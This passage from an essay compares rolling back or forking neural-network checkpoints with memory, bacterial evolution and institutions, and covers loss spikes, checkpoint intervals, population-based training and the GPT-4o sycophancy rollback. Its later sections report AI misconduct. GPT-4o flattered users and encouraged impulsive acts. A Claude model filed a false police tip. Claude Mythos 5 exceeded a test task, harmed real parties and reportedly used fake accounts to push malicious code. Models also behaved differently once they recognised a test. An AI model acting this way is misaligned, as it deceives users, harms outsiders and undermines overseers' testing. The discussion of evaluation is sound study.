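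The finding hasn't led to a better treatment. In *Effectiveness of Emotional Memory Reactivation vs Control Memory Reactivation Before Electroconvulsive Therapy*, Scheepens, van Waarde and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 66 patients to hear either an account of their own painful memories or neutral health information before each ECT session. Depression went into remission in 25% of the first group and 29% of the second. The trial ended early and could have missed a moderate benefit. The painful memories may also have been too old to disrupt, or the ten-minute wait before the shock may have been too long.

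Results with propranolol, a drug that blocks some effects of adrenaline, are also inconsistent. *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation* describes earlier experiments in which giving the drug around the time of recall reduced people's fear but left their factual memory intact. Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022), in *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, tested 91 volunteers to try to repeat one of their own laboratory's successes and found no such effect. The result is hard to interpret because the comparison groups hadn't clearly kept their fear either. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of propranolol*, pooled seven small trials for post-traumatic stress disorder and found a modest benefit. However, several of those trials gave the drug within hours or days of the trauma, so the pooled figure isn't a test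 of disrupting an old memory. Even when the method works, it weakens a response but doesn't return the brain to its state before the event.

In a hemispherectomy, the bluntest of these interventions, surgeons permanently remove or disconnect one half of the brain's outer layers, usually in a child whose severe epilepsy has not responded to drugs. In 2019, Dorit Kliemann and colleagues scanned six adults who had had the operation as children and found that the remaining half had adapted to the loss and contained the usual large-scale networks.

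### Averaging two brains

Averaging two brains would require matching their parts, as it does for independently trained networks. Human brains have matching regions, but there is no agreed way to pair their individual neurons. Fly brains are easier to compare because researchers can recognise many of the same neuron types in different flies.

*C. elegans* comes closest to meeting the requirement. An adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, and biologists have named every one, because the same cells appear in nearly the same places in each animal. The cells match because the worms share a developmental programme, which is the equivalent of a shared base model. But when Daniel Witvliet and colleagues mapped the brains of eight genetically identical worms of different ages in 2021, they found that roughly 40% of the connections between cells were not consistent across animals.

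Someone could average the number of synapses between each pair of named neurons in two worms, but nobody could build a worm from the resulting table. There is also no reason to expect the average to preserve what each worm had learned. If one had learned to approach a smell and the other to avoid it, a worm with the averaged connections might ignore it.

### Checkpoints of bacteria

Biologists can make something very close to a checkpoint of a genome. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain to watch them evolve. Each day researchers move 1% of every culture into fresh sugar solution, where it grows for between six and seven generations. Every 500 generations they freeze samples. The frozen cells stay alive, so the researchers can thaw an ancestor and grow it in the same flask as its descendants to see which reproduces faster. When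 the pandemic interrupted the experiment in 2020, they froze the populations and restarted them months later.

The freezer also lets them replay evolution. The solution contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population evolved the ability to eat it. In a study published in 2008, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski restarted that population from many points in its past to find out whether this had required a single very rare mutation or had depended on an earlier change. They saw no citrate-eaters among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, nor among 9 trillion descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples evolved the ability significantly more often, so the researchers could conclude that some enabling change had occurred by generation 20,000 without knowing what it was. In 2012,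 genome sequencing showed that the final step was a duplicated stretch of DNA that switched on a citrate-importing gene.

The method resembles forking a machine-learning training run from several checkpoints to see which ones lead to the same result. The replays are not exact, because new mutations arise at random and a small sample may miss rare variants. But a frozen vial holds many cells that can each multiply, so researchers can thaw a little, grow more and refreeze some without using up the checkpoint.

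Sexual reproduction is a form of merging. A child receives one version of most genes from each parent, and the combination usually works because both parents carry matching genes in the same places.

None of this preserves what an animal has learned. The bacteria's adaptations are in their DNA, while an animal's memories depend on its synapses, and the genome doesn't record how experience has changed them. Laboratories store mouse strains as frozen embryos, but a mouse grown from one doesn't inherit what its parents learned.

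### Teaching, writing and institutions

People pass on learning more slowly than networks do through the weight-sharing Hinton describes. A teacher can't transfer her synapses, so she has to talk, demonstrate and correct while the student's brain builds its own version of the skill. An important advantage of teaching is that the two brains don't have to match. The student can also question what the teacher says, whereas a copied network has every fault of the original.

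Writing reaches more people and outlasts its author, but it contains only what the author could put into words. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of gas laser. He found no one who had succeeded using written sources alone. Every successful builder had been in contact with people who already had a working laser, and some of those people couldn't say which details mattered.

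Institutions preserve skills by training new people before the old ones leave, so a skill can be lost when the work stops. In the 2000s the United States needed to make Fogbank again, a classified material used in some nuclear warheads. Few records of the process existed, and nearly all the staff who knew it had left. Engineers rebuilt the process from the surviving documents, but the product was not right. They eventually discovered that the original method had depended on an impurity in one ingredient, which modern cleaning removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have recorded or taught this. A copy of a network's weights includes such details whether or not anyone knows about them.

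## Whether going back to earlier weights removes a fault

Developers go back to earlier weights during training, usually after a loss spike, and after release, when a new version behaves badly. There is much more evidence from training, because developers may go back dozens of times in one large run and log what happens afterward.

### Loss spikes

In a healthy training run, the loss falls slowly, with small fluctuations from step to step. After a spike, the loss may return to normal within a few steps, stay high for hundreds of steps, or never recover.

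The K2 Team counted the spikes in all its pre-training runs with a single rule. For each step it took the median loss over the preceding 1% of the run, m, and the typical distance of the losses from that running median, the MAD (median absolute deviation). It then computed

z = (loss − m) / (1.4826 · MAD)

The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation, so z is roughly how many standard deviations the loss is above its usual level. A spike episode starts when z goes above 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps. In the largest *K2-Horizon* model, a one-step jump in loss from 0.89 to 1.07 gave a z of about 15, and the highest z was about 950.

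Short spikes usually do little harm. *BioMatrix* (2026) describes several during the training of a biological model on 304 billion tokens, all of which resolved without intervention. The developers compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike and found essentially the same loss on held-out data.

Wide spikes are more dangerous. According to *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), which describes a language model with about 300 billion weights, they can push benchmark scores down almost to random guessing. In the largest K2-Horizon model, one spike raised the loss from about 0.9 to 5.4. The loss stayed above 2 for 151 steps and still hadn't returned to normal after 433 steps, when the team abandoned that branch of the run. They resumed from a checkpoint about 2,100 steps before the spike, and it did not recur.

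### Detecting a spike and going back

The basic procedure is to detect the spike, stop the run, reload the weights and optimizer state from an earlier checkpoint, and resume training. Developers then either replay the same data or skip the data around the spike.

Google used the skipping version in 2022 for PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights. Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023) report in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* that Google's team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped roughly 200 to 500 batches (a batch is the set of examples used in one training step). The spikes did not return. The skipped batches caused no spikes when the team later trained the model on them, so the data alone could not explain the problem. Spikes seemed to occur only when the model trained on particular data while its weights and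 optimizer were in a particular state.

Skipping data isn't always necessary. Molybog and colleagues at Meta used the same method on a model with 546 billion weights, but most of its spikes went away on their own within about a dozen steps. *Every FLOP Counts* describes a way to avoid reloading as well. When the training software detects a spike, it leaves out that step's update and randomly mixes the step's data into later batches.

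An automatic monitor has to distinguish loss spikes that need a rollback from those that will recover on their own. *K2-V2* (2025), the K2 Team's report on an earlier model, describes a test that triggers a rollback only if, within a window of consecutive steps, the lowest loss is above one threshold and the highest is above a second, larger one. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the window was ten steps and the thresholds were 0.97 and 1.2. A single step with a very high loss can't trigger a rollback, because the losses at the other nine steps will be normal, below 0.97. Neither can a steady loss of 1.0, because no step exceeds 1.2.

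Every 30 minutes, the monitor applied this test to the last 35 minutes of training. If it found a spike, it restarted the run from the last checkpoint before the spike. The team saved checkpoints about every 250 steps, so a run that spiked at step 84,114 would restart from step 84,000. The thresholds are plain loss values, so engineers have to reset them whenever the run's normal loss changes.

The monitor can only react to spikes. The K2 Team looked for earlier warnings in the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, but the norm helped predict a spike only in the last ten steps before it. A rise of one standard deviation in the norm's logarithm during those steps went with nearly double the odds of a spike. The team suspects that a rise this late may be part of the spike itself.

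### K2-Horizon's rollbacks

The K2 Team reports 40 rollbacks during the pre-training of its largest model, 29 in the first phase and 11 in the second. Thirty-five of them followed a spike. The team counts only a return to a point before the latest checkpoint as a rollback. It calls a return to the latest checkpoint a restart, and restarts were its standard response to a spike, so the run went back to earlier weights far more than 40 times.

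The deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps of the first phase, which processed 7.05 trillion tokens in 210,000 steps. At about 33.6 million tokens per step, that is the work done on about 141.5 billion tokens, or 2% of the phase. The text could still be used for training, but the computing time was lost. Among other models in the family, the one with 3.7 billion weights needed a single rollback, while the one with 7 billion needed 43, including one of 22,124 steps.

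The team later discarded the branches containing 184 of the largest model's 267 spike episodes in the first phase (69%) and 38 of the 109 in the second (35%), so these spikes did not affect the final model's weights. These percentages don't measure how often going back worked, because if a run spikes, goes back and spikes again at the same step, both episodes count. A few such steps can raise the total considerably. The team also left 154 episodes in the accepted run, and there was no second run without rollbacks to show how much the rollbacks improved the final model.

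The hardest spike to remove was the one already mentioned, near step 199,555, where the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Replays from step 199,500 kept spiking, but a replay from step 196,000 passed the same point without a spike, as did four later resumes from step 199,500.

Spikes then appeared at later steps, near 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times. Each attempt went back only about 20 steps, so none of them appears among the 40 rollbacks. Training got past this stretch only after a rollback to step 200,000.

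A likely explanation is that a checkpoint saved just before a spike already contains the conditions for it. Rounding makes replays differ slightly, but over 38 steps the differences have little time to grow, so each replay reaches the same data in nearly the same state. Over 3,500 steps the differences can grow much larger. The K2 Team didn't test this explanation. It could get the run moving again without knowing the cause, but someone had to decide how far to go back. The team set no limit on repeated restarts so that a series of failures at one step would alert an engineer to a bad checkpoint.

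Going back further discards more training, and researchers at ByteDance have tried restarting from an average of checkpoints instead. They trained a small language model, with 3.3 billion weights of which 330 million were active at a time, at a very high learning rate until its loss spiked and did not recover. They then averaged three checkpoints from before the collapse and resumed training from the average. The new run passed the point of the spike and continued along the original path. This single test compared the new run only with the failed one, so it doesn't show whether averaging worked better than going back to one of the three checkpoints would have.

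### What causes the spikes

Sometimes the cause is bad data. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two spikes at the start of a run to text with very little variety, such as a single token repeated throughout a training sequence. Replaying the same data after a rollback could easily produce the same spike, so the sensible remedy is to remove the data.

PaLM's skipped batches were harmless later, so its spikes need another explanation. Molybog and colleagues attribute them to the Adam optimizer. Adam moves each weight by the learning rate times the running average of its gradients, divided by the square root of the running average of their squares. Suppose a weight's gradients vary randomly between +1 and −1. They mostly cancel in the first average, and with the usual settings a typical step is about 0.23 times the learning rate. If the gradients all have the same sign, the step is the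 full learning rate, more than four times larger. When successive gradients become correlated for many weights at once, the whole network takes an unusually large step. According to the theory, the direction of that step can be almost unrelated to the one that would reduce the loss.

Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, also found that the problem lay in the weights and optimizer state. They trained models with between 28 million and 1.4 billion weights at unusually high learning rates, which provoke spikes in small models. In one experiment, they skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from its recent level, and returned the optimizer to its previous state or the one before that. This only delayed the spikes. The rollback was much shorter than PaLM's, so the result doesn't show that longer rollbacks fail.

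The data had little to do with one spike that Chen and colleagues examined closely. In the worst prediction, the model saw "Command", the start of "Commandery", and gave almost all the probability to the wrong ending "ible", for a loss of 610. When they replaced "Command" with a comma, the loss fell to 12.7. Other small changes to the preceding text also lowered the loss, but they followed no pattern that could be used to filter training data. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes but made the model worse.

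Changing the network helped far more. Chen and colleagues added adjustable scaling factors to the layers that keep its internal signals within a normal range, and compared five pairs of runs that differed only in whether they had these factors. All the runs with the factors trained smoothly, without the short spikes that appeared in every other run.

This change did not prevent a slower kind of failure, which Chen and colleagues call a time-bomb spike. The run looks healthy for most of its length, then gets steadily worse and doesn't recover. The cause is in the last layer, which gives every possible next token a score. Adam tends to make the average score drift. This would be harmless with exact arithmetic, because the model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, and adding the same amount to every score leaves those differences unchanged.

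With the two-byte numbers common in training, the drift does matter. Near 3, this format represents values 1/64 apart, so scores of 3.0 and 3.9 remain clearly different. Near 300, the values are 2 apart, so scores of 300.0 and 300.9 both become 300. Chen and colleagues found that such rounding errors grew by orders of magnitude before each failure, and that failure came sooner with less precise numbers. Using either four-byte numbers or a simpler optimizer for the last layer prevented failure over the training lengths they tried.

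A checkpoint from the healthy-looking part of such a run already contains some of the drift. Chen and colleagues didn't test rollbacks against time-bomb spikes, but going back would presumably only postpone the failure unless the developers also changed the number format or the optimizer. This gives the sceptics' argument some support. Rollback is enough for a spike that depends on an unlucky combination of data and state, but when the training procedure steadily produces a fault, developers need to find out why.

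### How often to save a checkpoint

Hardware failures force developers to go back to earlier weights even when the loss is normal. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) cites 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, while Meta was training a model with 405 billion weights on up to 16,384 processors. Each interruption destroys the work done since the last checkpoint. Saving more often reduces the work lost, but each save takes time.

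The standard formula for this trade-off assumes that failures strike at random. Let δ be the time one save takes, M the average time between failures, and T the interval between saves. Saving uses a fraction δ/T of the running time. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves and costs T/2, so failures waste a fraction T/(2M). The total is

cost = δ/T + T/(2M)

A short interval makes the first term large, and a long interval makes the second term large. The cost is lowest when they are equal, which gives

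T_best = √(2δM)

This is the Young–Daly formula, named after John Young, who published it in 1974, and John Daly, who later refined it.

Lablup applied the formula to a cluster of 504 processors, where a save took about 18 seconds and training sessions failed every 56.2 hours on average. The best interval between saves was about 45 minutes. During the main phase the operators saved every 133.5 minutes and lost 2.2% of the running time, compared with about 1.3% at the best interval. In a later phase, with a slightly longer save time, they shortened the interval to 81.5 minutes and came within 0.1 percentage points of the minimum loss. The interval evidently only needs to be roughly right. The formula leaves out the time spent loading the checkpoint and data at each restart, which averaged another 33 minutes.

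*Every Activation Boosted* (2025) derives the same rule for Ling-1T, a language model with a trillion weights, and reports a chosen interval of 48 minutes. That would be the best choice if, for example, the run failed once a day and each save took 48 seconds.

The formula also assumes that operators notice a failure at once. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) shows that the best interval is longer when detection takes time. Late detection also means that the latest checkpoint may already contain the damage, which no choice of interval can prevent. The K2 Team could go back 4,217 steps only because it still had a checkpoint that old.

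A complete checkpoint of the largest K2-Horizon model would take about 5 TB, seven times the size of the weights. Saving one every 250 steps for 450,000 steps would produce 1,800 checkpoints, and keeping them all would take about 9 PB. The K2 Team therefore deleted most older checkpoints over time, usually keeping one for every 5,000 steps. It also copied completed checkpoints to storage outside the cluster.

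The saved file also has to be intact. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion weights for which an error during saving corrupted the checkpoint at step 3,009. The next stage of training had to start from the checkpoint at step 2,909, so the model lost only 100 steps of training.

### The GPT-4o rollback

Going back is simpler once a model is in service, because the operator only needs to send users' requests to the previous weights and doesn't have to resume training. The best-documented case involves an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that it validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

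The update combined several changes, intended among other things to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

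Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the favourable results and released the version, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing the new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025, and it reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

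This is good evidence for the optimists. OpenAI removed the update five days after the release began, while its explanation of the cause was still provisional. It didn't have to work out which change was responsible, let alone which weights. A precise edit would have required a theory of where sycophancy lay in the network and time to test it.

The rollback removed the whole update, including any improvements in memory and problem-solving that OpenAI had wanted to deliver. It returned sycophancy to its earlier level, which was not known to be zero. OpenAI described the restored version only as more balanced, and people at the company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update. To avoid repeating the mistake, OpenAI planned to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and revise its training methods.

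Developers sometimes roll back a deployed model because of automated monitoring rather than complaints or impressions. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its smaller model o4-mini less than a week after deploying it. It was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

The notes for January to May 2026 list no rollback of a model's weights. The closest case is a setting for how long GPT-5.2 could reason before answering, which OpenAI lowered by accident in January and restored on 4 February. That September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model's predecessor stayed in use.

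### Keeping old versions available

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from the models ChatGPT users could choose. Many users objected, often because they preferred GPT-4o's warmer manner, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI could do this without retraining because it still had the weights.

The episode also shows that people may disagree about what counts as a fault. OpenAI had spent the spring trying to make GPT-4o less flattering, and some users now wanted the old personality back. A rollback can give either group the version it prefers, but it can't show which version is better. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but did not change the version it sold to developers at that time.

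A developer can restore an old model only if it keeps the weights. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of later models that see significant use inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. The promise doesn't oblige Anthropic to keep the models available to customers. OpenAI gave users 90 days' notice before removing the reasoning model o3 from ChatGPT and 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5, but its release notes don't cover what happens to the weights.

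The K2 Team instead published 380 checkpoints from its six models. Anyone who downloads one can restore it without the team's help, so preserving it no longer depends on one organisation.

### What a rollback leaves in place

For a rollback to work, the developer must choose a checkpoint from before the fault appeared, and the loss does not reliably show when that was. The K2 Team saw this in its model with 3.7 billion weights. At one checkpoint during a later stage of training, the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by about 28 percentage points, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by about 15 points, but the loss did not spike. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint that the team evaluated.

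Old checkpoints can help to date a fault, but only if a test can detect it. Suppose a developer has 90 checkpoints, one for every 5,000 steps of a run, and a fault that persists once it has appeared. Testing the middle checkpoint shows which half of the run to search, and repeating this finds the right interval in at most seven tests. The citrate experiment with frozen *E. coli* used a similar method to date an unknown mutation. For a model like K2-Horizon's largest, the interval would still contain about 168 billion tokens of training. The developer would learn which checkpoint to go back to, but not which data had caused the fault or how to avoid it next time.

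To replace a faulty model for every user, a developer also needs control over the weights. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for everyone because the model ran on computers it controlled. If a serious fault turned up in one of the published K2-Horizon models, the K2 Team could withdraw the files and recommend an older checkpoint, but copies on other people's machines would still work.

Restoring earlier weights doesn't undo what a model has already done. People who made decisions on the advice of the sycophantic GPT-4o still faced the consequences. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, and restoring an earlier version of Claude could not have retracted it. Anthropic disclosed the incident that October.

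## Whether testing copies can replace understanding

A rollback can only return to weights that training has already produced. A developer who wants a better network but doesn't know which weights to change can fork the network, treat each copy differently and keep the one that does best on tests. Sotala proposed this for digital minds in general, and developers of language models now use forks to choose training data and settings.

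### Forking as a controlled experiment

In a drug trial, each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so nobody can see how the same patient would have fared otherwise. Even an identical twin isn't an exact substitute, because twins have had different experiences. Researchers compare groups instead, and need enough people in each for individual differences to average out.

Forking a network avoids this problem. Both runs start with the same weights, optimizer state and position in the data, so apart from small rounding effects, any later difference comes from what the developers changed. They can measure the rounding effects by running the unchanged branch twice.

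Developers can also compare two checkpoints by giving both the same training. *K2-Horizon* reports that when the K2 Team taught its smaller models to write code, starting from a checkpoint already trained on mathematics worked better than starting from the general one. The team could choose the mathematics checkpoint without knowing why it worked better.

A fork's result may hold only for the checkpoint where it began, since Truong's checkpoints differed in how they responded to the same disturbance.

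### NVIDIA's data tests

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's paper on a language model with 120 billion weights, describes several experiments of this kind. In two of them, NVIDIA tested new training data on Nemotron 3 Nano, a smaller predecessor it had already trained on 25 trillion tokens.

The first dataset consisted of programming problems written by other language models. NVIDIA repeated the last 100 billion tokens of Nano's training, 0.4% of the total, with the new data added, and compared the result with the original Nano. NVIDIA wanted the data for Super, which uses about 12 billion weights for each token, compared with about 3 billion for Nano. Each test therefore took roughly 0.1% of the computation needed to pre-train Super.

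The new data was only 0.2 billion tokens, but scores rose by one to two points on the programming tests HumanEval, MBPP and CRUXEval-O. On HumanEval, which has 164 problems, that means two or three more problems solved. Because scores rose on all three tests, the effect is probably real, though small.

The second dataset contained multiple-choice questions. NVIDIA took Nano's checkpoint at 24.9 trillion tokens and trained it on another 100 billion, of which 1 billion came from the new questions. The table gives the gains as numbers of problems, based on the standard sizes of the tests.

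| Test | Before | After | Approximate gain in problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 77.22 | 77.51 | 41 of 14,042 |
| MATH Level 5 (hard competition problems) | 78.55 | 79.05 | 7 of 1,324 |
| AIME 2024 (a school mathematics competition) | 53.3 | 56.7 | 1 of 30 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 74.8 | 75.2 | 1 or 2 of several hundred |

The largest gain in points, on AIME, comes from a single problem. To judge the other gains, suppose that on 5% of the problems one model is right and the other wrong. If neither model is better, each of those problems is like a coin toss, and after n tosses one model typically leads by about √n. MMLU would have about 700 such problems and a typical lead of 26, so a lead of 41 is suggestive but could be luck. MATH Level 5 would have about 66 such problems and a typical lead of 8, which is more than the 7 that NVIDIA found.

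This calculation covers only luck in the choice of problems. Training also adds noise, because the same data in a different order would produce slightly different weights. NVIDIA describes the gains as consistent but gives no error bars. It also doesn't say whether the earlier scores are from the checkpoint at 24.9 trillion tokens or from the finished Nano. If they are from the checkpoint, some of the improvement may come from the extra 100 billion tokens rather than from the new questions.

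Repeating the runs would settle most of this. Three runs with the new data and three without would show how much scores vary when nothing important has changed, and would process 2.4% of the tokens in Nano's full run.

### Forks that test settings

NVIDIA trained most of Super's layers with four-bit numbers, which make computation faster but less precise. To test whether more precision would help near the end of training, it switched a copy to eight-bit numbers at 19 trillion tokens and trained it to 20.6 trillion. The loss improved, but none of the benchmark scores showed a lasting gain, so NVIDIA kept the four-bit format. A developer who looked only at the loss might have chosen the eight-bit copy.

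Another change of format, applied to the whole model, helped NVIDIA understand a problem in Super's training. A growing number of gradients were exactly zero, which can mean that some weights have stopped learning. In two otherwise identical runs of Nano, four-bit training produced about three times as many zeros as two-byte training. When NVIDIA switched a partly trained four-bit model to two-byte numbers, the zeros fell back to the usual level. The four-bit format had been rounding very small gradients to zero, and the damage was reversible.

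However, late forks show only what data does when added near the end of training, which may differ from its effect over a whole run, and they can't test most changes to the architecture. Because pre-training takes most of the computing time, the K2 Team made its main choices beforehand. It set learning rates with a rule fitted to models of several sizes, and chose its data mixture by predicting benchmark scores at full scale.

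### Population-based training

In NVIDIA's tests, people decided what to change and which result to keep. Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind automated both steps in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017). Their method tunes hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that a developer normally chooses before training.

1. Start a population of networks, each with its own weights and hyperparameters.
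2. Train them all separately for a while.
3. Score each network on the measure that matters, such as accuracy on held-out data.
4. Replace the weights and hyperparameters of a poor performer with those of a better one.
5. Change the copied hyperparameters slightly at random, and return to step 2.

Three copies of the toy network can illustrate one round. All start at (2, 3, 1) and train once on the input 1 with the answer 8, using learning rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.1. The first two copies' losses fall from 1 to 0.51 and 0.19, but the third copy overshoots and its loss rises to 4.16. The third copy therefore receives the second copy's weights, (2.12, 3.08, 1.04), and its learning rate of 0.02, without anyone having to work out why 0.1 was too large. A random change might then move the third copy's learning rate to 0.024.

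The networks don't have to wait for one another, and no central program has to direct them. The review *Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2020) describes the method as among the most widely used of its type and mentions populations of 20 to 40.

The main weakness of population-based training is that it favours immediate results. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) gives the learning rate as an example. Lowering it usually improves a network's score at once, because the weights stop jumping around, but it also slows later learning. Good hand-designed schedules keep the rate high for much of the run. Population-based training tends to select copies that lower the rate early, and they end up worse than a network trained on one of these schedules. The paper's method takes account of how fast a network is improving as well as its current score.

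The computation required is another obstacle for large language models. A population of 20 needs about 20 times as much as a single run. The K2 Team pre-trained its largest model only once. It later made five specialists from copies of the finished base model, but it merged them instead of keeping the best one.

### Ten thousand agents from one set of weights

Copies can also do useful work without any change to their weights. In September 2026, OpenAI used many agents (language models that carry out long tasks with tools) to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The agents proved that when a smooth outside force acts on a fluid starting at rest, the fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time.

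According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had around 10,000 agents working at once, all running on one internal model. They found the proof in about 88 hours, sending 2.7 million messages and writing about 130 billion tokens, or about 270 messages and 13 million tokens per agent.

Ten thousand agents can run on fewer than ten thousand copies of the weights. The weights stay fixed, so a server can load them once and use them for many conversations at the same time. The agents differ only in their input text, such as instructions, notes and messages. This also let OpenAI replace the model with a further-trained version partway through, because the new model could process the existing text.

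OpenAI's procedure resembled population-based training, except that it shared text between agents instead of copying weights. OpenAI didn't know whether the Navier–Stokes problem would end in a proof or a disproof, so it gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was promising, moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the new result. Later it collected each group's most useful ideas and passed them to the others.

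Selection works especially well for mathematics because a computer can check a finished proof. OpenAI used GPT-6 Astra to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step. The translation took another 17 hours. Nobody needed to know how the model had found the proof, and most of the attempts could have failed without changing the outcome. Most qualities that people want in a model can't be tested this completely.

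### What copies cost

Storing copies takes little hardware. The K2 Team released 68 checkpoints of its largest model. If each is as large as the final weights, at 758 GB, they total about 52 TB, which would fit on two 30 TB hard drives.

Running a copy costs more, because the weights have to be in fast memory. Holding 758 GB takes at least ten 80 GB processors, before counting the memory that conversations need. Many agents can share one loaded copy, which spreads this cost, but each agent still uses computing time for every token it writes. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost of the Navier–Stokes effort in the "millions of dollars".

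Sotala's claim that a copied mind costs only its hardware therefore holds for neural networks, but the hardware for running thousands of copies at once is expensive. Select-and-test methods also add the cost of running the tests.

### What selection misses

Choosing the copy with the best score can mislead even when the test is fair. Suppose 100 copies are equally good, and luck moves each score up or down by about one point. The best score will typically be 2.5 points above the average, although the winner is no better than the rest. Testing the winner again on new questions removes this bias.

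Selecting copies by their test results improves only what the tests measure. NVIDIA based its multiple-choice questions on a training set associated with MMLU and followed MMLU's format, so a higher MMLU score might partly reflect familiarity with that kind of question. OpenAI's release tests missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o, and running the same tests on more versions would not have revealed it.

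Copies also share their faults, so they can't be relied on to catch one another's mistakes. A fault may still appear in only some runs, because language models choose words partly at random and small differences build up over a long task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a serious case in which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests new models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

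All 43 runs used the same model. A tester who ran the task once would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With ten runs, the chance falls to about 10%. Running many copies helps, but the tester must also know what to look for. The model had internet access during these runs, as was then normal for UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, so it could reach people who had no part in the task.

### Tests that a model recognises

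Select-and-test methods assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in use, which is doubtful if the model can tell the difference. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models easy to oversee are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

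A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the effect by giving models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line cut the rate of cheating from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the earlier Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 cheated less either way, but the line made its advantage look much bigger. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

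Models can also do worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found this in all six models they studied when they compared behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and a false description shifted them in the opposite direction from a true one. A model that guesses the wrong purpose may therefore look less safe than it is.

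These findings make selection harder to trust, because a developer could keep a copy that passed by recognising the test or discard one that failed by misreading it. Models newer than Mythos 5, for example, behaved better after the cybersecurity incident, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

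### Longer and more varied testing

Defenders of select-and-test can reply that a network can be tested more thoroughly than any person ever has been. A copied network can start every test from the same state, without the practice effects that complicated the anaesthesia study, and testers can change one sentence at a time. This is why Peralice could measure the effect of a single line.

Copies also let testers compare what a model says with what it does. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), UK AISI researchers built simulated versions of the cybersecurity incident. They let the model act in some runs, and also asked it directly about the situation. Mythos 5 often attacked even where it said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. It also often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. With a person,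 asking first would reveal the purpose of the test, and asking afterwards would invite excuses.

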